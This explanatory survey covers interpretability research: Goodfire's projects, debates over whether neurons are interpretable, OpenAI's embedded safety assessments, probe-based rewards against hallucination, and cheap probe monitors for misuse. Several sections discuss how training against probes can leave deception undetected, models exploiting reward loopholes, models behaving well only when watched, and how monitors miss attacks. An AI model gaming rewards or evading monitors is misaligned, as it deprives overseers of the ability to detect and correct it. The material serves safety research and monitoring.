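One of Goodfire's first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up that had trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, which consists of DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. Goodfire analysed the model and found that it relied mainly on the fragments' length, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Scientists had not published data on whether fragment length could help diagnose the disease. Goodfire calls the discovery a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

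The model's reliance on fragment length doesn't prove that length is a sign of Alzheimer's. Suppose most of the patients' blood came from one clinic, whose way of storing samples broke the DNA into shorter pieces. The model could then score well by recognising the clinic. But once researchers know that the model uses length, they can measure it in a new group of patients whose samples were all treated the same way. Without the analysis, they wouldn't know what to check.

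Goodfire also worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from the model. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic are looking for biomarkers and for ways to check medical models' predictions. The approach goes back to a paper that McGrath co-wrote, in which researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

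This work has little direct effect on the risk that a model will deceive its users or resist control, because a model that reads DNA fragments doesn't converse with anyone. The work's main value for safety is probably that it pays for research and lets researchers test whether their tools work. A laboratory experiment can expose a mistaken interpretation of a biological model, whereas an interpretation of a language model's aims is much harder to check. Success with biological models also doesn't guarantee that the same tools will work on a large, general model that may be aware that people are examining it.

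### Tracing bad behaviour to training examples

Goodfire's work on a language model from Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, is more directly relevant to safety. Developers often train a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, as in RLHF. A dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to work out what the model will learn by reading them.

Goodfire's researchers developed predictive data debugging, a method for predicting, before a full training run, which behaviours a set of preference pairs will strengthen or suppress. They tested it on Ai2's Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes the model's preference data, training recipes and versions saved partway through training. This let them alter one part of the process and compare the result with the official model.

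Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo generally more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when someone asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged an answer.

A prompt might ask for a scene in which a chemist explains how to make a poison. If the preferred response includes a working recipe and the rejected one is a refusal, training makes the recipe more likely. The rater, human or AI, may have chosen the first response only because it was the better story, but the model can still learn to give recipes whenever a request looks like fiction.

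The researchers then tested changes to the data that they hoped would reduce harmful compliance while keeping the general improvement. Ai2's account gives no figures for how well the changes worked, so it is better evidence of what caused the harmful compliance than of whether the changes reduced it.

The method also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, a change that nobody would have thought to test for. The stories are harmless, but developers could miss a dangerous change for the same reason. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o.

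Commercial and safety interests overlap closely here. A bank adapting a chatbot and a laboratory worried about misuse both want to know which training examples cause a fault, preferably before they pay for a full training run. Neither has to make the model less capable to benefit. However, someone could also use the method to choose examples that train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. For most commercial models, only the developers have the training data the method requires, so the benefit depends on whether they use the method.

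### Are most neurons understandable?

In October 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim about neural networks. Transformers alternate attention heads with layers of neurons, simple units that each compute one activation. Researchers once hoped to understand networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed this to superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

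In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He is partly correcting himself, since he helped find some of the original examples at OpenAI. He now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. He also trained a version of InceptionV1 with newer design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version.

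As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes that neurons branch out as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, as separate halves. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, but the new figure also depends on how strongly a neuron must respond for the response to count, and on what researchers regard as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as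 a working hypothesis and advises against relying on a single score.

His colleagues published more formal tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model that contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

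AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time. This test was relatively easy because the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real neuron with the simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

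Researchers outside Goodfire had reached related conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons needed no more parts than those built from sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron fires for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and adds "John" both times. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

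### The sceptics' replies

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports three researchers' doubts about Cammarata's essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

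Potts doesn't dismiss interpretability as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, he described the field's successes as rising fast.

Other critics, researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. They reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models within a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person trying to explain one prediction therefore has about 20 times as many neurons to consider in the largest model as in the smallest.

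Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons that Goodfire's rule kept rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, which is still small.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants to see the method tried on nonsense text, patterns new to the model and prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text might do something else on these inputs. If switching off weak activations barely affects average error but disables a rare harmful behaviour, the test would treat those activations as unimportant.

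Knowing what each neuron detects may not be enough to explain how a model works. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't use superposition but expects it in the residual stream, the shared set of numbers through which layers pass information to one another. Cammarata says it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

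Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Without any labelled examples, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. These results are better evidence of a safety benefit than the 90% figure. They suggest that neurons can be a low-effort tool for safety work, but not that anyone can now inspect a large model and rule out deception.

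### Frontier developers as customers

Early in 2026, a critic asked McGrath in an online discussion whether the leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this highly unlikely and called them terrible customers. There are only a few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. That price would give a company a strong reason to develop the technology itself. Goodfire's best techniques would also probably require big changes to a developer's training system, and it would be hard to make those changes without revealing how the techniques worked.

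McGrath didn't rule out all sales to these companies. He thought Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring a finished model, and he wanted to be able to supply a training technique if it met a high safety standard. He also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic thought a frontier developer was more likely to start with a partnership and then buy Goodfire.

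The critic also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, and had in some cases kept the agreements secret. This made it harder to trust Goodfire to respond well if its techniques turned out to be risky. McGrath agreed the criticism was fair and said that Goodfire's default paperwork no longer included such agreements. He declined to discuss details and hoped the company's future conduct would earn trust. Changing the paperwork doesn't by itself release people who had already signed, and they may know most about the company's earlier decisions.

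OpenAI's interest grew after its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the AI had caused them, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They discussed an acquisition at more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, another way.

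McGrath had underestimated how much a frontier developer might want Goodfire's help, but the attempted purchase fits his view that such a company would rather own the technology than pay for access to it. The talks also suggest that a developer may pay far more to understand dangerous behaviour once that behaviour has damaged its business. If so, commercial demand for this kind of safety work could become large, but only after the damage has occurred.

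### The embedded assessment at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would place staff inside OpenAI to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workplace, conflicts of interest, disputes and delays before publication. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

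Depending on the assessment, the visiting researchers can get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to study models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses.

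The other assessors have more clearly independent roles. Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with findings for both the company and the public.

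Critics think the whole programme falls short. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers consider the actual terms far more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

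Contract work may reduce risk more effectively than public reporting, because OpenAI's researchers can change a training run at once if Goodfire finds that it is rewarding deception. A public report might appear after the model is already in use. But outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI's models are safe need an assessor that will tell them when the company ignores a warning. Goodfire's stated role gives OpenAI's researchers first access to what it learns, so the public benefit depends heavily on what Goodfire later publishes.

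## Using interpretability to train models to hallucinate less

Companies that sell AI systems have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to reward a language model for correcting or withdrawing its own false claims. The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when the probes also monitored its answers. The work added to a dispute about safety, because a probe that developers use in training may no longer be a reliable check on the trained model.

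### Rewarding a model for fixing its own claims

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and coding because a program can easily check the answers. Checking a long answer about history or law can require a web search for every claim. Prasad and colleagues hoped to avoid most of that work by using the model's activations, which often contain information about whether a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently.

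The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, to extract about five million checkable claims from Gemma's answers and check each one twice with web search. They kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. Gemini classed 65% of the claims as supported and 23% as hallucinations, and the rest remained unsettled.

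The team then showed Gemma its false claims and asked it to keep, correct or retract each one. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim.

The team used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. A localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is false. A correction probe and a retraction probe estimate whether Gemma has successfully corrected or retracted a false claim.

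During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes an answer, and the classification probe flags claims that it rates as at least 70% likely to be false. Gemma writes 32 responses to each flagged claim it trains on, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each response, and the probes read the copy's activations rather than those of the model being trained. The reward therefore depends only on the text the model writes, so changes to the model's own activations can't raise the reward directly.

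If $c$ is the correction probe's score and $r$ is the retraction probe's score, the main rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = c, \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(r-\lambda).$$

Retractions get a smaller reward than corrections because admitting doubt is easier than supplying the truth. $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises when retractions exceed 40% of the total, which pushes the model back towards corrections. The team also limits $c$ and $r-\lambda$ to between 0.1 and 0.95. The frozen copy also checks the wording, and an unreadable response gets a reward of −0.2. A vague response gets zero, as does keeping the claim.

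### A book that doesn't exist

In one test answer, the trained model cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Valiant published a famous paper on the theory of learning that year, but no such book. The localization probe marked the citation as a claim, and the classification probe flagged it as probably false. The model then wrote "actually, let me check that" and, without looking anything up, said that there was no known book of that name and that Valiant had presented the work in research papers. Gemini graded this as a successful correction.

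To see how training encourages such a response, suppose the model writes four responses to the citation instead of 32, and $\lambda$ is zero:

| Response | Probe score | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book doesn't exist; Valiant published the ideas in papers | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| I don't recognise this book, so please check it | 0.80 | 0.52 | +0.19 |
| Some details may be wrong | Not used | 0 | −0.33 |
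| The citation is correct | Not used | 0 | −0.33 |

The average reward is 0.33. Training makes the responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, and it reinforces the specific correction most strongly.

After training, the team used the probes again to pick the best of 32 responses. The system corrected or retracted depending on which was most common among the 32, using the response of that kind that the probe scored highest. It inserted this response into the answer, and the model continued writing from there.

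### How far hallucinations fell

Most of the 58% reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes. These are averages over three training runs:

| Version | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma without inserted responses | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma with inserted responses | 9.6 |
| The same, after allowing for successful and harmful responses | 7.4 |

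The last row subtracts 3.1 false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted, and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly disowned.

The largest drop, from 15.8 to 9.6, came from the model writing fewer false claims in the rest of the answer after a few admissions of error had been inserted. It also made slightly fewer claims overall, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but this change is too small to explain the drop. The original Gemma achieved a 31% reduction with the same probes and insertions, so reinforcement learning added about 27 percentage points. A customer who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction in the second row.

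The full system still missed 44% of the model's false claims. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the original Gemma kept it more than a third of the time, but the trained model never did. This is probably because keeping a flagged claim always received zero reward in training.

About 3% of answers went badly wrong. In one, the model was discussing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, when it wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

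The probes worked better than asking Gemma to grade itself. When the team used the probes' scores to pick the best of 256 responses from the original model, 34% of the picks succeeded, compared with 22% when it used Gemma's own written grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that it couldn't express in writing. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own grades made it hallucinate more. Supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training data did better, reducing hallucinations by 39% in the full system. But the fine-tuned model's own answers contained as many false claims as before. The reduction was only about 10% when the team counted corrections and retractions that the model wrote separately, without inserting them into the answers.

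The model's other abilities changed little. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest fall was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and most scores moved by less than a point. But some of these tests may be poor at detecting damage. The team measured the original Gemma at 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark where Google had reported 83.8%, and attributed the gap to differences in prompting and scoring. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Taken at face value, these results are differential safety progress, because hallucinations fell without any general rise in capability.

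Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so any consistent error in its judgement would affect both. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

The probes were also far cheaper than Gemini. Each training step needed scores for 32,768 responses. At one web search per response and $35 per thousand searches, Gemini would have cost $344,064 over 300 steps, while the probes cost $3,818 in computing time. This comparison leaves out the labels for the correction and retraction probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 responses to produce them, which would cost about $23,000 at the same rate. Including that one-off expense, the probes would still be about 13 times cheaper.

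### Did the probes still work afterwards?

Prasad and colleagues worried that the correction and retraction probes might work less well on the trained model, since training had pushed the model towards high scores on them. They chose the best of 32 responses twice, once by running the probes on the frozen copy and once by running them on the trained model. About 55% of the chosen responses succeeded either way.

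The localization and classification probes also worked almost as well after training. Without insertions, they caught 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% of the original's. This is weaker evidence, because training never rewarded the model for changing what these two probes detected.

Hallucination was also a fairly easy case, because the model could earn a high reward by doing what the researchers wanted. Prasad and colleagues found that the model learned to do this more easily than it learned to fool the probes, but they accept that further training might change the result.

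### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, has a more ambitious plan for using interpretability in training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he describes current practice as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. He proposes "intentional design", which means looking at what a model is about to learn from each example and choosing which parts to keep.

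McGrath illustrates this with a text of simple arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate, which the developer may not want.

Training relies on a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would affect its error. To see what the pirate text teaches, Goodfire compares the gradient with the features from a sparse autoencoder. For feature $i$, it calculates

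$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient for the activations at that token. A value far from zero means the example strongly affects that feature. The pirate text affected features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

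The obvious way to block the pirate lesson is to remove the pirate direction from the gradient. If $d$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the developer replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - (g \cdot d)\,d.$$

In a model with three activations, suppose the pirate direction is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (4, 1, 0). Removing the pirate component from the gradient leaves (0, 1, 0). But the training text is still full of pirate speech, so the model can reduce its error by learning to produce it. With further training, the model will eventually represent the same habit in another way. McGrath calls this fighting against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model.

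McGrath reports that other algorithms can select among the lessons without this problem, and names several that inspired Goodfire's work, but gives no results for the pirate example. A developer could also handle that example by rewriting the texts in ordinary English, but intentional design is attractive because it could work during training, one example at a time, without new data. McGrath imagines another language model monitoring each update and using written principles to decide what the trained model should learn.

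Goodfire presents the hallucination experiment as an early example of intentional design, but it fits the term only loosely, because Prasad and colleagues changed the reward and left the rest of the learning process alone. Their results provide little evidence about whether developers can keep one lesson from a gradient and discard another.

### Interpretability as a test set

Critics object that training a model on a safety measurement ruins the measurement. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of this argument. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warned that penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would no longer be able to see a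 model's behaviour where they most needed to.

Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in a test and a probe catches 80 of them. Developers then train the model to avoid setting off the probe, and on the next test the probe flags only 8 answers. If the probe still catches 80% of deceptive answers, the model now gives 10. If the probe's detection rate has fallen to 8%, the model still gives 100. The probe's result is the same in both cases, so the developers would need some other check to tell them apart.

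Amodei wants to keep interpretability as that other check. Machine learning researchers hold back a test set, examples that a model never trains on, to measure what it has really learned. Amodei proposes using methods such as RLHF as the training set for a model's alignment and interpretability as the test set. Developers of commercial models should therefore be very hesitant to train directly on features or other interpretability results. They should also avoid checking the test too often during one training run, since each adjustment they make in response leaks a little information about the test into training.

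Byrnes agrees with the critics about today's language models but thinks other designs might avoid the problem. People seem to find it rewarding to believe that a friend is happy, even when the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to something inside the brain. Byrnes suggests that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and the reward changes desires without directly rewriting the beliefs it depends on. He later added that such a system could still learn to repeat behaviour that happened to go unnoticed. Goodfire's method has a similar separation, since the reward probes read a frozen copy of the network that training never changes, but it could have the same weakness.

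### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire answers the critics partly by pointing to the frozen copy, which McGrath says kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The essay also proposes using different interpretability methods for training and testing. Training methods have to use little compute because they run constantly. Testers need to examine a model thoroughly only once before release, so they can use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating it.

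This would help only if the two sets fail in different ways. McGrath concedes that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He considers all the proposed solutions hypothetical and thinks they need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026). Developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow that but forbid training on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that it shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda adds that interpretability isn't yet reliable enough to be a test set anyway, and knows of no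 trustworthy lie detector for models.

Nanda considers some versions riskier than others. Developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes may end up with a model that no probe can read, whereas those who train against a fixed probe might still be able to train a new probe afterward. Nanda also expects less harm from training for purely practical goals, such as adapting to a user's language and culture, than from trying to train away deception. On that view, a company could reduce hallucinations this way with little harm to safety testing, but the evidence from hallucinations wouldn't apply to the cases that matter most.

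A critic replied that the argument depends on keeping one detector out of training. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still inspect its written reasoning and its activations. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the critic argued, they have nothing deeper to inspect. Nanda answered that "activations" covers many possible measurements, and that breaking one kind of probe may leave others working.

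Another commenter noticed that RLHF already does something similar. Its reward model is a language model with a simple scoring layer on top, which amounts to a probe on the last layer's activations. Developers have trained on such scores for years without obviously damaging interpretability. But a reward model predicts what people will approve of, so this experience is weak evidence about the effects of training against a probe for deception.

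### Other experiments with probe rewards

Researchers outside Goodfire have tried the frozen-copy method on written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) wanted to remove padding, which they define as the steps a model writes after it could already give the right answer. They found it by interrupting the model after each step and asking for an answer. They trained a probe to recognise padding from a frozen model's activations, then gave no reward to responses that the probe scored as heavily padded.

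Padding fell by 11% to 100% on four kinds of task. The 100% drop was in mathematics, where only 0.6% of answers had counted as padded to begin with. On coding problems the rate fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A language-model judge that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of the coding responses as free of padding, up from 49%. The probe still distinguished padded from unpadded reasoning after training. Final accuracy on the coding problems fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of about four problems out of 131, which could be chance.

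The method can also serve capabilities research. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts et al., 2026) used it to train a model that writes practice problems for other models. Watts works at Goodfire and also co-wrote the hallucination paper, so this isn't a fully independent test. A problem counted as useful if the learner solved it in one to three of eight attempts, and a probe on a frozen model predicted which problems would qualify. For one learner, the share of useful coding problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. But about 74% of the problems now concerned sorting and ordering, while the most common topic before training had made up 32%. The model had learned to score well on the probe with a narrow range of problems. A hallucination experiment could miss a similar failure if it measured only the average error rate.

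Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report the least encouraging results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three tasks with loopholes that let a small model earn reward without doing what the designers intended. Unlike Goodfire, they ran their probes on the model being trained, which they consider more realistic for large training runs. In the coding task, penalising the model whenever a probe flagged a response failed in most runs. Discarding the flagged responses preserved the probe's readings better, though some runs still exploited the loophole.

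In one of the researchers' tasks, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for detail, which encouraged it to hallucinate. Even after the researchers improved the setup, the probe reduced hallucination by only 9%, while a strong language model acting as judge reduced it by 86%. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to exploit the task.

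The frozen copy may explain why Goodfire did better, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Goodfire rewarded its model for fixing errors, whereas the biography task rewarded the model for making them, so the probe had to counteract that reward. Nanda had predicted that training on internals would work best when the model has an acceptable alternative that is nearly as rewarding. A company that adds a hallucination probe to a reward based on user approval could face a situation closer to the biography task, since users may like detailed answers whose errors they can't spot.

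Wong and colleagues also found that training with one tool can make other tools less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who plans to train with one and test with another. In coding runs that used a language model as the judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. All four were language models reading the same text, so tools that work on different principles might lose less accuracy.

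The critic who wanted a detector kept out of training expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone first showed it was harmful, and called this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda replied that outside researchers could do the checking, and considered giving the job to someone on MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Nine months later, MATS supported the study by Wong and colleagues. The test most needed for McGrath's proposal is to train a model against a probe for deception and then search for the deception with a different interpretability method, which neither that study nor the experiments with frozen copies did.

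## Cheap monitors that read a model's internal activity

A developer can also leave a probe out of training, run it while people use the finished model, and step in when it flags a dangerous request. Researchers first used probes to find out what information each layer of a network contains. AI companies now use them to catch misuse, largely because they take little compute to run.

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training isn't reliable enough on its own, so they add monitors. The obvious monitor is a second language model that reads every conversation. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, acknowledges that the added cost and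 refusals made that system less practical to deploy. Stopping people from getting help with weapons is a safety aim, so monitoring for such requests is dedicated safety work. But a company also has a commercial reason to make the monitor cheap and to avoid refusing legitimate customers.

### Why a probe costs so little

A language model computes activations in every layer for each token it reads or writes. A probe uses these existing activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. A second model used as a monitor has to process the whole conversation again and compute its own activations.

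Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A simple probe that reads all of them does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so for each token it needs

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations. A small monitoring model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

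Screening a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each takes $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations with the second model and about $4 \times 10^{14}$ with the probe. Developers often combine the two in a cascade, where the probe screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the second model. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. At that rate, the cascade needs about $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, 18 times fewer than the second model alone, and the probe accounts for less than 0.1% of them. Further savings would therefore come almost entirely from making the probe accurate enough to pass on fewer exchanges.

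The published figures also allow a rough estimate in money. Suppose the main model costs one cent per exchange, or $10,000 for the million. If Anthropic's first-generation monitor adds 23.7%, the relative costs that Cunningham and colleagues report imply these bills:

| Monitoring system | Cost relative to the first generation | Cost for a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | $2,370 |
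| One classifier that reads prompts and answers together | 150% | $3,555 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | $659 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | $83 |

The dollar amounts are approximate, partly because the researchers built their own version of the first-generation system for the comparison, and its overhead may not be exactly 23.7%.

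The system with the probe uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of the saving. An updated version of the larger classifier cut compute to a third by itself. The final system uses about one-eighth of the compute of the cascade without a probe.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This misuse is hard to detect because security staff and students ask similar questions for good reasons. The Google DeepMind team trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them only on users' messages, not the model's answers.

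The simplest probes worked badly on very long prompts. Such a probe scores each token and averages the scores. Imagine a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which a harmful request takes up 20. If those 20 tokens score 5 each and the others score −1, the average is −0.88, and the probe treats the prompt as harmless. The team's preferred design calculates a weighted average, $\bar v_t$, for each run of ten tokens ending at position $t$, and keeps the highest:

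$$\text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t.$$

In the example the score is 5, so the probe flags the prompt. Training an existing design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The team compared its probes with Gemini models that it had instructed to act as monitors:

| Monitor | Everyday prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attack requests missed | Long attack requests missed | Overall error |
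|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The overall error also includes other tests, and it counts false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure, the preferred probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, while Flash missed 14%.

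False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million prompts ask for help with an attack and the rest are harmless. At the rates in the table, the preferred probe would flag about 91 of the attack prompts and about 7,000 of the harmless ones. If the company refused every flagged prompt, it would turn away about 77 harmless prompts for each attack prompt it caught.

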